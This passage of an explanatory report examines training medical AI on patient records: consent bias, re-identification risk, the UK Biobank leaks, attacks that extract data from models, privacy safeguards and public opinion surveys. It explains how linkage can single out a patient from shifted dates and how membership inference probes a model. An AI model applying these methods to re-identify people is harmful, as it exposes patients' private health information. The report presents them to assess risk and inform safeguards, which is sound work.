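The distortion argument is weaker against asking new patients when they register. They answer before anyone knows how their illness will end, which removes the most damaging link between consent and outcome. Some link remains, because people who already feel very ill may be less willing or able to reply. In the studies that de Man and colleagues pooled, 90% agreed when hospitals asked during intake. The New Zealand registry is a warning that there can be a serious gap even at this rate. A hospital that asks at registration should therefore compare its consenting patients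 with its overall totals every year, even if its consent rate is high.

Asking separately for each project probably makes the distortion worse. In the same pooled studies, 90% of patients gave broad consent and 79% agreed to a specific study. The studies differed in many other ways, so the gap may have little to do with how broad the request was, but repeated requests give people more chances not to answer.

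This does not justify waiving consent for every project that mentions bias. Laurijssen and colleagues reviewed an article on biobanks in which consent counts as impractical only if the missing people reduce the potential value of the dataset. Applicants can often test this before they apply. They could ask a few hundred patients for consent, compare the ages, diagnoses and deaths of those who agree with the hospital's totals, and show the ethics committee how far the predicted risks would shift.

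## What can happen to patients whose records are used

Committees in the US, Canada and Australia may waive consent only if patients face little risk, and the argument from easy rescue also assumes that the risk is small. Porsdam Mann and colleagues supported that assumption with a 0.02% yearly chance of a breach at a health care provider. But a training dataset is an extra copy of the records, often held by someone else, so a provider's breach rate is weak evidence of how safe it is. Someone may match a de-identified record to a name, or the people entrusted with a copy may lose control of it. A model may also reveal details of the records it learned from, and a project can hurt people even if every record stays secret.

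### Matching a record to a name

Anyone looking for a particular person in de-identified data has to match the records to facts from elsewhere, such as a news story, a social media post or personal acquaintance. Researchers call this matching linkage.

Suppose Anna, who is 62, is one of the 70,000 patients in the X-ray project, and her neighbour knows it. The dataset includes 500 women her age, and a fifth of them had at least three X-rays. For simplicity, suppose also that the gaps between X-rays are spread evenly over 100 days.

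| What the neighbour knows | Women in the dataset who fit |
|---|---|
| Anna's sex and age | 500 |
| She also had at least three X-rays | 100 |
| The first two were about six weeks apart, give or take two days | About 6 |
| The first two were exactly 42 days apart, and the third came 17 days later | 1 |

The hospitals shifted all of Anna's dates by the same amount, as in MIMIC-CXR, which left the gaps between them unchanged. With the exact gaps, there is only a 1% chance that any of the other 99 women also matches, so the neighbour can read Anna's radiology reports. In practice, gaps cluster around standard follow-up times, so an attacker might need another fact or two to identify a patient.

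Knowing that Anna is in the dataset makes her record much easier to identify. If the hospitals had X-rayed three times as many people and given the company a random third of the records, about 16 of their patients would fit the six-week description. For someone who didn't know whether Anna's record was included, a matching record would then have a one in 16 chance of being hers, instead of one in six.

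According to *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues, 2026), the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney compared 81 news stories containing the word "hospitalized" with a hospital dataset from Washington State. Using ZIP codes, diagnoses and admission dates, she matched 35 of the stories (43%) to exactly one patient each. The state then restricted access to the data. People whose accidents make the news are easier to find than most, so this rate does not apply to ordinary patients. But HIPAA still allows a limited data set to contain full ZIP codes and dates.

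Most of the work in such an attack is finding the stories, reading them for ages and injuries, and searching for matches. Language models can do this for thousands of people at once, so they have probably made linkage much easier, though it is less clear by how much. An oversight committee at UK Biobank wants a statistical analysis of the risk that takes account of the latest models, including Anthropic's Claude and Mythos, and of what participants post on social media. In its report, UK Biobank (2026), the committee criticizes research on re-identification for lacking hard evidence. A model can't find unpublished facts, but a former partner or an employer may already know them.

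### The UK Biobank exposures

UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012 and at first let them download de-identified data to their own computers. Journals often ask researchers to publish their code, and some researchers accidentally posted participants' data with it on GitHub, a website for sharing code. UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, says it first found such data online in 2022. Rocher and Morley report in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that UK Biobank had issued at least 80 legal takedown notices by early 2026. One file contained millions of hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people.

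In March 2026 the *Guardian* showed that it could find a volunteer in these data. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* reports that the journalist needed only the volunteer's month and year of birth and details of a major operation. Collins replied, correctly, that the volunteer had given the newspaper this information herself, but friends and colleagues often know such things too. medConfidential's *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* (2026) overstates the risk when it argues that anyone who knows "anything" about a person can read the rest of their record. The known facts must be unusual enough to single the person out, though an operation and a birth month often are.

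The next exposure was deliberate. On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 seemingly relevant listings. Most offered statistics that were already public or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer participants' records, one of which described data on all 500,000 people. In two of the three cases, the lead researcher at a Chinese hospital said that someone outside the approved project, a postgraduate in one case and a temporary employee in the other, had used a registered colleague's account. The origin of the third listing is still unclear.

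By then UK Biobank required most researchers to work on its online platform, which blocked downloads of the original files. Researchers could still download their results, and nobody checked what was in them. UK Biobank believes that the people involved altered the data before exporting it. medConfidential estimates that the main tables total about 20 gigabytes, which would cost a couple of pounds to download, and says that answers to a questionnaire about participants' sex lives also leaked.

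Alibaba took the listings down, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. But that belief relies heavily on what the hospitals involved have told it, which it cannot verify, and its own monitoring had missed the listings. An investigator it hired obtained participants' records linked to one listing, so at least one seller had real data. Older copies may be a bigger problem, because about 1,500 institutions were allowed to download data before August 2024 and about 700 have failed to confirm that they deleted theirs.

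Data leaked even though every participant had consented and UK Biobank had approved the projects, so neither consent nor approval prevents a leak. Patients whose records are used without their consent, however, have not accepted that risk as the participants had. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concludes that oversight has to continue after researchers get access.

### Getting records out of a model

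A model mostly learns general medical patterns from patients' records, but it can also memorise details about a single patient. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) uses tuberculosis to show the difference. A model should flag possible tuberculosis in a 36-year-old with a cough and weight loss. But if it predicts tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and a sore knee because that patient's diagnosis was in the training data, it reveals private information about the patient.

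In a more limited attack, called membership inference, the attacker tries to learn only whether a person's record was in the training data. The attacker already has some of the record and checks whether the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, is lower on it than on similar records the model has never seen. Learning that a record was in the training data reveals little if the model was trained on a whole hospital's patients, but it reveals the person's diagnosis if the model was trained only on patients from an HIV clinic.

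Tonekaboni, who works at MIT, and her colleagues tested EHRMamba2, a model that learns from sequences of medical codes much as Comet does. It was convenient to test because researchers can access its training data, MIMIC-IV, and compare the model's output with the real records. The team took part of a patient's history, removed any codes directly related to a sensitive diagnosis, and had the model simulate many continuations. They flagged the patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the continuations.

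| Sensitive diagnosis | Patients who have it | Flagged from age alone | Flagged from the first 50 codes | Flags that were correct | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 4.7% | 0 | 23 | 41% | 1.8% |
| Substance abuse | 6.7% | 0 | 162 | 58% | 8.4% |
| Mental health | 6.0% | 0 | 202 | 72% | 11.4% |

Someone who knows only a patient's age therefore learns nothing sensitive from this model. They could learn more if they had the patient's first 50 codes, but they would then already know a lot about the patient, and the model would still miss most cases.

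A model can guess correctly without having memorised anything, as a good doctor might. The model's prediction of HIV for one patient was reasonable because the patient had very few CD8 cells, a type of immune cell. The model also predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its simulations for a 48-year-old with a history of falls who had briefly visited the emergency department. Tonekaboni and colleagues see no relevant clue in that record, but heavy drinking is a common cause of falls, so the model may have based its guess on them.

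To test whether the model was recalling a particular patient or applying a general pattern, the researchers changed the patient's age and left everything else the same. If the model had memorised that patient, its confidence in the prediction should fall when the age no longer fits. In the two examples they present in detail, one of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, the prediction held at nearby ages, which suggests a general pattern. Membership inference, which tries to determine whether a patient's record was in the training data, also did poorly. Scores for 10,000 records showed no statistically significant difference between patients in the training data and others, even when the attacker had more than a thousand tokens of a patient's history.

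Patients with rare conditions need more protection. Researchers prompted a model with an age and a diagnosis or procedure that occurred only once in the training data, and found two worrying cases, involving dependence on sedatives and a mild manic episode. The diagnosis or procedure codes in those prompts already pointed strongly to the sensitive category, so the model may have revealed little more. Patients over 85 make up about 5% of the MIMIC-IV dataset and are easier to identify, so a memorised record would do them more harm.

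Zhumagambetov and colleagues also used MIMIC-IV, but they attacked synthetic data, which consists of made-up patient records like those Delphi-2M can generate. They trained four types of generator on intensive care stays and tried a range of known membership attacks on the output. The attacks failed when the training set was large enough. The researchers also tried an attack that used records from a different intensive care database, which is closer to what an outsider could do.

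This is good news for hospitals that want to share such data, but it was tested under narrow conditions. The training data came from 16,320 patients and covered nine measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, plus a few facts like age and marital status, but no diagnoses or notes. Unlike Tonekaboni's team, the attackers could not query the generator and saw only the invented patients.

Neither result shows how great the risk is for models trained on free text. Zhumagambetov and colleagues mention an audit in which synthetic financial documents contained real names, phone numbers and email addresses copied from the training data. Larger language models also tend to memorise more, so EHRMamba2's results don't show that a much bigger model would be safe. UK Biobank's committee sees a "reasonable prospect" that people could prompt a model trained on participants' data to reproduce that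 data. It cites no case of this happening, and the MIT results suggest that it would be hard with coded records. The concern is much stronger for models trained on doctors' notes.

### Harm without a leak

Rocher and Morley recount that in 2024 a group promoting racist pseudoscience was filmed claiming to have obtained UK Biobank data. Ploug worries about this kind of harm, which also affects members of an ethnic group who never joined the study. Differential privacy, a mathematical protection described below, doesn't prevent this harm, because the method is designed to preserve general findings. A data access body can refuse such a project, but only if the applicants describe it honestly.

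People can also feel wronged by a use that the rules allow, even if their data never becomes public. A Scottish government survey asked more than 130,000 schoolchildren about subjects such as bullying and sexual experiences. medConfidential says the form promised not to share the answers, but a separate website said researchers might get data on individuals. A charity set up by the government then advertised the data to outside researchers. After an outcry, the government and researchers deleted the data.

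Some UK Biobank participants reacted similarly. After newspapers reported that insurance companies had used its data, 31 people withdrew, and another 166 withdrew after reports about access by researchers in China. By 22 May 2026, a month after the sale listings became public, 158 people had confirmed that they were leaving and 109 were undecided. More participants had by then left over approved access than over the breach. All these numbers are very small compared with the roughly 425,000 people UK Biobank could contact.

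### How often research data have injured anyone

UK Biobank has let researchers use its data for 14 years and knows of no case in which a researcher or outsider identified a participant without that person's cooperation. Sweeney and the *Guardian* identified people to show that it was possible. The best-documented injuries come from systems used for care. In Finland, a hacker stole therapy notes from the company Vastaamo, and in 2020 patients received threats to publish their notes unless they paid. Tonekaboni and colleagues cite a $20 million lawsuit against Stanford Hospital as a reason to audit medical models, but that case was about leaked records, not a model.

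The lack of known victims is better evidence against some kinds of abuse than others. If criminals had blackmailed thousands of UK Biobank participants, some would have gone to the police or the press. But an employer who rejected a job applicant after looking up their psychiatric history would tell nobody, and the applicant would know only that they had been rejected. UK Biobank itself learned that its data were for sale only after a tip-off. The absence of known cases is therefore not a reliable basis for estimating the risk.

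The X-ray project could reasonably count as minimal risk if the images stayed in a controlled system and staff had cleaned the reports carefully. Few people could do much with a stranger's chest X-ray. The same claim would be hard to defend for psychiatric notes that any approved researcher could download, even if the two datasets were equally likely to leak. The 0.02% figure measures only how often breaches happen, so it doesn't reflect how badly they hurt people.

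### What safeguards can do

A secure data environment mainly prevents stray copies, but only if somebody checks what researchers take out, as UK Biobank discovered. The charity closed its platform on 23 April 2026. Checking every export by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so the charity is buying an automated system, which it expects in early 2027. UK Biobank's notice to researchers, *UKB-RAP*, set out a plan to reopen in stages from September, at first without any downloads. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reports that an outside security firm had approved the platform by 22 October, but UK Biobank was still waiting for official permission. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* invites researchers to a meeting on 16 December about the staged reopening.

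Other environments have similar gaps. HDR UK's *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* counts about 100 in the UK. It says most strictly limit what researchers can take out, but no mandatory standards exist. The UK government's *Oral statement to Parliament* (2026) promised new guidance on controlling research data.

AI training makes output checks harder. Staff can spot a row in a table of death rates that describes only two people, but nobody can tell by reading a million model parameters whether they contain Anna's history. An environment must therefore either test each trained model with attacks like the MIT team's before releasing it, or keep the model inside and let users send it questions.

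Federated training leaves no central copy of the records to steal, but the parameter changes that hospitals send out can reveal something about their patients. Hospitals can reduce this risk by encrypting the changes so that the coordinator sees only the total. The finished model can still memorise records, just as a centrally trained model can.

Synthetic data still expose an unusual patient if the generator copies that patient's record too closely. Leaving unusual patients out avoids this but makes the data less useful for studying rare diseases.

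Differential privacy is the only one of these safeguards that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It requires that the result of an analysis, or of training, be almost equally likely whether or not any one patient's record was included:

P(result with the patient) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the patient) + δ

The same must hold with the two sides swapped, and for every possible set of results. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection, and δ (delta) allows a small chance that the guarantee fails. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that Anna is in the data. Ignoring δ, the result can raise this to at most 52.5% with ε = 0.1, and to about 75% with ε = 1.1. With ε = 8, a value that developers of large models often accept, the limit is 99.97%, which guarantees very little. Cynthia Dwork, who co-invented the method, suggested values of ε between 0.01 and about 1.1, according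 to Zhumagambetov and colleagues.

Differential privacy reduces accuracy, mostly for small groups. To publish a count with ε = 0.1, the standard method adds random noise that changes the count by an average of ten, up or down. This hardly affects a count of 10,000 deaths, but it makes a count of 12 patients with a rare disease useless. In model training, the usual method limits how much any one patient can change the model's parameters, then adds noise to each update. The model therefore learns least from patients with unusual illnesses, because the limit removes more of their influence than it does for other patients.

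Zhumagambetov and colleagues argue that differential privacy would make their generators less useful without improving privacy, since the attacks they tried already fail. That is a fair point about those attacks, but differential privacy's guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, which matters when strangers may keep a model for decades.

### Taking a patient out of a trained model

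If a patient objects after training, the developer can't easily remove the effect of their record from the model. Each training update starts from the parameters produced by earlier updates, so the record affected how the model learned from every patient after them. Its effect isn't confined to a particular group of parameters. Retraining the model without the record removes its effect, but may cost millions of dollars for a large model.

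Machine unlearning is a family of methods for doing this with less computation. One method divides the patients into, say, ten groups, trains a separate model on each and averages their predictions. When Anna withdraws, the developer retrains only the model that saw her record, which takes about a tenth of the computation and removes her influence completely. But each model learns from only a tenth of the patients, so predictions for rare diseases again get worse. The saving also disappears when many people withdraw at once. If UK Biobank's 158 confirmed withdrawals were spread at random over ten groups, all ten models would almost certainly need retraining.

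Other methods keep the trained model and adjust it until it no longer predicts Anna's record unusually well. These methods are fast, but it is hard to prove that they worked. The obvious test is a membership attack, but such attacks could barely detect patients in EHRMamba2 even before any adjustment, so a failed attack afterwards would prove almost nothing. Adjusting the model too far can even leave Anna more exposed. If it now predicts her record much less well than the records of similar patients it wasn't trained on, an attacker can tell that someone tried to remove her.

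Unlearning also can't change anything the developer has already shared. UK Biobank can stop supplying a participant's data to new projects, but it can't be sure that 700 institutions have deleted their old copies. A participant's withdrawal also doesn't change the parameters of Delphi-2M or the invented patients that the model has already generated.

A model trained with strong differential privacy would be nearly the same without Anna's records, so she would have little reason to withdraw to protect her privacy. This protection wouldn't satisfy James, who objected to helping with the project at all. For patients like him who miss the chance to object before training, the hospitals in the X-ray project could require the company to leave those patients' records out when it trains new versions.

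## What patients and the public accept

Some patients, like James, object to a project even if it never harms them, and a hospital that doesn't ask can only estimate how many there are. Understanding Patient Data's *A State of the Nation* (2026), a July review of British attitudes to health data, includes a May poll of 1,279 UK residents aged 16 and over. In the poll, 40% were comfortable with the use of their own health data, 49% said it depended on the situation, and 11% were not comfortable.

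The review adds the first two groups together and reports that 89% are comfortable. This overstates support, because people who say "it depends" haven't yet agreed to anything. In the X-ray project, they would probably want to know who the company was and what it planned to do with the images. The share who believed the health service had strong protections to keep health data safe also fell, from 58% in July 2025 to 52% in May.

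### Research, AI training and AI in care

Surveys on this subject cover at least three different questions: whether researchers may use a person's records, whether developers may train AI on them, and whether doctors may use AI in that person's care. The same person can answer these questions differently. For example, a patient might gladly contribute an old X-ray to a training set but still want a radiologist to read their next one.

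Two recent US surveys measured attitudes to the use of AI in care, not to the use of patient records to train it. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026. Of these adults, 72% said it was extremely or very important that a doctor or other provider tell them when using AI in their care. The share who wanted to know was 81% when AI was analysing a scan and 56% when it was scheduling an appointment, and 63% of adults wanted more say over whether providers use AI in their care.

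The University of Michigan's *AI in Healthcare* reports, with results from November 2025, that 54% of US adults want a doctor to ask permission each time they use AI for a purpose like diagnosis or choosing a treatment, 32% want only to be told, and 14% want neither. It also cites earlier research in which people cared more about being told when AI is used in their care than when their health information is used. Quoting the 54% as support for opt-in consent to AI training therefore probably overstates the demand for it.

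Even a trained facilitator can struggle to keep discussion of training AI on patient records separate from discussion of how AI is used. DARE UK's *A pilot public dialogue* (2026) describes workshops on AI trained on sensitive data in which the conversation kept drifting to ChatGPT and similar tools. In *Let's talk AI*, which covers discussions of training models inside secure data environments, participants insisted that AI should remain a tool and not make decisions. That demand is reasonable, but it concerns how the finished model is used rather than whose records it is trained on.

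### Surveys on AI training

In the UK, support is lower for AI development than for other uses of health data. Understanding Patient Data's *UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* reports that, in the May 2026 poll, 45% supported using the data for research, 43% for planning services and 35% for developing AI and digital tools. The Health Foundation's *How does the public feel about health technologies and data?* (2024) asked a much larger sample about AI systems for the NHS and found more favourable views.

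*Listening to Patients’ Voices on the Use of AI in Health Care* (Chandrasekaran, Takale and Moustakas, 2025) analyses a Canadian survey that asked about training AI with and without consent. *Advancing artificial intelligence ethics in health and genomics* (Lee, Yoo and Kim, 2025) reports a survey of South Koreans. *Perspectives of Black, Latinx, Indigenous, and Asian Communities on Health Data Use* (Rinderknecht, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of people in the US from groups that earlier surveys had mostly missed.

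| Survey | Respondents | Question | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding Patient Data | 1,279 in the UK, May 2026 | Support for using patient data to develop AI and digital tools | 35% |
| Health Foundation | 7,201 in the UK, June to July 2024 | Happy for own health data to help develop AI systems for the NHS | 29% for any data, 46% for some |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | 6,904 in Canada, November to December 2023 | Comfortable with scientists using own health data for AI research, with informed consent | 64.7% |
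| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | The same people | Comfortable with AI research on de-identified health data without explicit consent | 47.4% |
| Rinderknecht and colleagues | 199 in the US, mostly Black or Asian | Comfortable with own medical information being used to build AI tools | 64.3% |
| Lee and colleagues | 1,002 in South Korea, January 2023 | Willing to provide electronic medical records for future healthcare AI | 72.8% |

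The Canadian question about de-identified data is the closest to the X-ray project, and it is the only one in the table explicitly about using data without asking the patients. A small majority, 52.6%, was uncomfortable. Comfort was 17 percentage points lower than for identifiable data used with consent, so removing names did not make up for the lack of consent. True comfort levels may be slightly lower, because Chandrasekaran and colleagues left out about 3,200 people who had not answered all the AI questions. Those who remained were more often men and people with high incomes, who tend to be more comfortable.

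Probably about 58% of the same Canadians were comfortable with AI as a tool in health care, seven points fewer than were comfortable with AI training with consent. The study's abstract gives the figure as 44.6%, which would make the gap 20 points, but the body of the paper describes that group as "moderately comfortable" and puts those who were uncomfortable at 42.4%. The scale had no neutral answer, so the remaining 13% were presumably very comfortable.

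South Korea's high figure is the share of people who said they would provide their records if asked. Support was lower for genetic data, at 64.1%. South Korean law lets researchers use pseudonymised records without asking, and the survey doesn't show whether people accept that law. The question also came straight after one about whether respondents would use healthcare AI themselves, so some may have thought they would be providing their records in return for using it. More than three quarters of respondents had been to college, and people who join online panels are generally more at ease with technology than the general population.

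Rinderknecht and colleagues recruited through a university medical centre and a research database, so their respondents are not typical either. But their survey asked about more than comfort, and 91% of respondents wanted to be notified if their information helped build AI, while 83% thought they should be paid. US hospitals rarely notify or pay patients. Announcing the X-ray project on a website would hardly satisfy those who wanted to be notified, and none of the legal rules on waivers gives patients a right to payment.

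Among the Health Foundation's respondents, 59% were happy for AI developers to use data about their eye health, but only 44% said this about their sexual health. Both figures include people who would share any type of health data. A yes-or-no question about "health data" can't capture this difference, and neither can an opt-out that covers the whole record.

### Who receives the data

People's answers also depend on who gets the data. In the May 2026 poll, 47% supported NHS partnerships with research organisations, 42% with pharmaceutical companies and 35% with technology companies. The first two figures had each fallen by six points since early spring. In an earlier survey that Understanding Patient Data cites, 69% trusted their GP practice with their data, compared with 34% for the national government.

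German surveys about research in general, which don't single out AI, show the same pattern. In a national telephone survey, Dotter, Haug and colleagues (*Sharing health data for research purposes*, 2025) found that people were very willing to share their health data, but their willingness depended on the recipient. In *Health data sharing in Germany*, 43% of respondents would share with public research institutions and 29% with private ones, while 66% would not share with technology companies.

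Health insurers were the most popular recipients in that German survey, at 57%, but in the UK, insurers are among the least trusted. This is probably largely because most Germans get their health cover from a public insurer, while Britons mainly know insurers as companies that set premiums. So a ranking of trusted organisations from one country may not hold in another.

Trust also varies with age. Among UK residents aged 65 and over, 68% trusted national NHS organisations with their data and 47% trusted private health care providers. Among those aged 16 to 24, the figures were 55% and 52%. The gap was much smaller in the younger group, mainly because they trusted the NHS less.

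One person can also hold both views, though a poll would record only the one they had in mind when answering. Kuo, O'Hanlon and colleagues held focus groups in the UK for *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research* (2026). In an account from the University of Oxford, a participant said that with her "person-hat" on, she had many reservations about giving data to companies. With her "patient-hat" on, she would share it with almost anyone who might speed up a treatment for her long-term condition.

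### Differences between social groups

The clearest social divide is in the Health Foundation survey, which classified people by the occupation of their household's main earner. Among senior managers and professionals (group A), 16% were unhappy for any of their data to be used to develop AI for the NHS, compared with 39% in group E, which includes casual workers and people who live on benefits.

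Uncertainty may explain part of that gap. When asked whether technology improves care, 22% of group E said they didn't know, compared with 6% of group A. The answers on AI training add up to 100% without any "don't know", so unsure people may have chosen the safest option. People in group E were also less likely to feel they had some say over how the NHS used their data (31%, compared with 57% of group A).

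In Canada, people with lower incomes were likewise less comfortable with AI research on their data, with or without consent, and women were less comfortable than men. Differences by race are harder to generalise about. White and Black Canadians were less comfortable than Asian Canadians with data being used without consent, while ethnic minority respondents in the British poll were more supportive than average in several areas.

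Understanding Patient Data concludes that people's experience of health care affects their willingness to share records more than any demographic trait does. People whose care has gone well are more willing, while those who have found errors or insensitive remarks in their notes are more suspicious. If that is right, a hospital could win over some critics by correcting their records, which would also improve the training data.

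### What wording does

In 2024, NHS England found that 83% of people trusted the NHS to keep their data secure. Most of the difference between that figure and the 52% in the May 2026 poll probably comes from the answers people could choose. NHS England let people only agree or disagree, while the later poll added "unsure", which 27% chose. About a fifth gave a negative answer in both, so the extra option mostly showed how many people had no firm view. The fall from 58% to 52% is better evidence of a real change because both figures come from the same series of polls.

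Answers also depend on whether the question gives an example. North East and North Cumbria ICB, an NHS body in northern England, tried two ways of learning what 16- to 24-year-olds think (*Engagement with young people*, 2025). It hoped for at least 250 answers to an online survey but got 41, so it put some of the questions in social media polls, which 139 people answered. Similar shares were happy for it to use their records for research, 68% in the survey and 73% in the polls. For other uses, 51% were happy in the survey but only 23% in the polls. The survey had explained that such uses might include responding to a rise in flu, whereas the polls seem to have said only "non-research". Both groups were small and self-selected, but the gap is too large to be just chance.

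*Enabling secure and self determined health data sharing and consent management* cites one finding that 79% of Germans would share anonymised data for research and another that 88% prefer opt-in to opt-out. Most of these people would agree to share their data, but they want to be asked first. In the survey of young people in northern England, 71% likewise wanted to approve any sharing themselves, but nobody chose the option of not sharing at all.

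People who prefer opt-in don't always reject opt-out. *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* (Tully, Bozentko and colleagues, 2018) cites a small study in which some people preferred opt-in but would accept an opt-out for practical reasons. A survey that records only people's first choice will miss this. A committee deciding on a waiver may find it more useful to know what people would accept than what they prefer.

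### The opt-out paradox

In the May 2026 poll, 27% of respondents thought they had opted out of sharing their health data, although the official rate in England was about 5.6%. Those who said they had opted out were more confident than average in the NHS's protections (64% against 52%) and more supportive of using data to develop digital tools (42% against 35%). Even among people comfortable with the use of their own data, 41% said they had opted out. That is about 16% of the sample, or three fifths of everyone who reported an opt-out.

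Understanding Patient Data calls this the opt-out paradox. It suggests that opting out often reflects informed caution, because people who know more about health data tend to support its use and also want more control over it. If so, an opt-out is a poor sign that someone opposes research.

That may be true of some people, but the poll is weak evidence for it, because many of the 27% have probably never registered an opt-out. England has other opt-outs besides the national one, and the poll covered the whole UK, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap between the poll and the official figures. Women in the poll also reported fewer opt-outs than men, while the official figures show more among women. The people who say they have opted out are evidently not the same group as those who have, so their confidence in the NHS is a poor guide to the views of real objectors.

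Some respondents may tend to say yes whatever the question. That could explain why younger people and people from ethnic minorities reported more awareness of data use, more support for it and more opt-outs. The poll took place a few weeks after sellers had offered UK Biobank participants' records online, yet 43% of people who remembered news stories about UK Biobank said the stories had made them more supportive of using patient data. Some may have been thinking of other stories, but a tendency to say yes would also help explain this figure, which is hard to take at face value.

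About twice as many people are uncomfortable with the use of their data as have opted out. Many don't know they can, as 36% of respondents had not heard of the choice and another 21% were unsure. Opting out also takes some effort, and people may never get round to it. Radboud found a similar gap when it began asking patients directly. England's national opt-out has no setting for people who object only to AI training.

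Many people are also undecided. In May 2026, 49% of people who had not opted out did not know whether they would do so in future, up from 38% ten months earlier.

### When people hear the evidence first

Most people who answer these polls know little about the subject. In a 2023 survey, 61% of people in the UK said they knew very little or nothing about how the NHS uses data. A citizens' jury is a way to find out what people think once they know more. The organisers choose a small group that resembles the population, let it question expert witnesses for several days, and ask it for a verdict with reasons.

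Tully, Bozentko and colleagues ran two such juries in Greater Manchester, each with 17 members and lasting three days. The jurors had to decide whether an NHS body should be allowed to link GP and hospital records for research and other purposes beyond care. The records would not include names, but there would be a small risk of patients being identified. A health researcher argued for wide use of the records, and the coordinator of medConfidential argued for patient control.

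At the end, 33 of the 34 jurors supported the use of the records. Twenty-four wanted an opt-out, six wanted opt-in, down from ten at the start, and three thought it was enough for the NHS to publish its plans. The number who would give access to a drug company investigating a genetic disease rose from 12 to 22, and the number who would give it to an insurer setting premiums rose from two to four. Overall, 17 jurors became more willing to share data widely, and two moved towards more patient control.

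*Commercial use of health data* (Tully, Hassan and colleagues, 2019) reports the closest test of the X-ray project. Two juries of 18, in Manchester and York, spent four days considering eight proposed uses of NHS data. In one, a large software company wanted patients' symptoms, diagnoses and outcomes, without names, to train its software to help diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The table combines the two juries' results.

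| Proposed use | Jurors in favour before (of 36) | Jurors in favour after (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| NHS staff help paramedics recognise strokes | 30 | 35 |
| University researchers help GPs find frail patients who need extra care | 30 | 22 |
| University researchers improve care for alcohol-related problems | 23 | 29 |
| University researchers forecast demand for emergency departments | 26 | 23 |
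| Drug company studies which diabetes prescriptions work best | 18 | 27 |
| Software company trains a program to help diagnose sepsis | 13 | 30 |
| App developer designs personal fitness plans | 7 | 2 |
| Health club chain compares members' heart attack risks | 9 | 0 |

Before hearing any evidence, 36% of the jurors accepted the sepsis project, about the same share as supported AI development in the 2026 poll. After hearing the evidence, 83% of the jurors accepted the project. Many of those who changed their minds about commercial uses said they hadn't known what safeguards existed.

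Evidence also made jurors less willing to support some projects. Support for the frailty project fell, although university researchers would have run it, because jurors doubted that the NHS could afford the extra care and thought some older people would find it intrusive. The health club chain lost all its supporters even though it wanted only totals, not individual records. Jurors could see no public benefit in helping a health club, and they cared more about the purpose than about the risk to privacy, so a committee that checks only whether data are de-identified would miss their main concern.

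These results have limits. The data programme commissioned the 2019 juries to judge its own plans, and its director was both a witness and a co-author of the paper. One juror complained that the programme had already decided and had left discussion of commercial uses until people were tired. The juries were also small enough that a few forceful members could sway the result. In the 2018 study, two juries heard the same witnesses, but support for giving councils access rose from four to ten jurors in one and stayed at six in the other. The sepsis question didn't mention what the company would charge the NHS for its software.

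*Exploring Consent to Use Real-World Data in Lung Cancer Radiotherapy* describes a two-day jury in 2022 that included people with cancer and carers. The jury decided on an "informed opt-out" for anonymised treatment data. In four online workshops described in Ipsos' *Understanding how the public feel decisions should be made*, 47 people discussed access to health data for AI research. They compared individual choice with group decisions and with letting someone decide on patients' behalf, and often suggested a combination.

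Juries are better evidence than polls of what people would accept if they had time to learn about the issue. But most patients whose records a hospital wants to use have not had that time. Until somebody explains the project to them, many will react as the jurors did on the first morning.

### What majority support can justify

Most polls ask people about their own records, so the results are useful for estimating how many patients would agree to the use of their data. But one patient's agreement is not permission to use another's record. The 40% who are comfortable with the use of their data have not said that a hospital should also use the data of the 11% who are not.

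Majorities often bind minorities, usually because one decision has to apply to everybody, as when a town votes to build a bypass. That reason usually doesn't apply to training medical AI, because a hospital can leave out an objector's X-rays and train almost the same model. It is stronger for a rare disease, where each record matters more, but then the views of people with that disease matter most, and a national poll will include hardly any of them.

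Overruling objectors would also affect some groups more than others. According to the Health Foundation's figures, a hospital that used everyone's data for AI would go against the wishes of more than twice as many people in group E as in group A. But if the hospital left objectors out, the model would learn less about the poorest patients. The hospital could reduce both problems by finding out what these patients fear and changing the project, for example by guaranteeing that the clinics they use will get the model.

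Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that patients have a duty to share their records, while Ploug argues that they have a right to decide. Neither position depends on popularity, and anyone who cites a survey figure as a moral argument for one should be ready to accept a figure that favors the other. The discomfort of 52.6% of Canadians would not cancel a duty to share, nor would a right to decide disappear because 75% of Britons would share at least some data for AI.

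Surveys matter more to a committee weighing the public interest, because they can show which uses would surprise people and which conditions would reassure them. An Australian committee judging whether patients would have refused the X-ray project would learn more from the sepsis question than from a poll about research in general.

The juries give the best evidence of how the public would treat objectors, because jurors had to choose a rule for everyone. In the 2018 study, almost all the jurors wanted researchers to have the records, and 30 of the 34 also wanted patients to have a choice. A hospital that cites the jurors' support for using records without consent should give patients that choice.

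## Disputed projects and what followed

The jurors in Manchester and York could question witnesses about a project before giving their verdict, but in the best-known disputes over patient records, most patients found out after their records had been used, usually from a journalist or a press release. Hardly any had agreed to the use, but regulators and courts rarely decided the cases on that ground. They asked whether the hospital or health service had the authority it claimed or, in lawsuits, whether patients could show an injury.

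### Foresight

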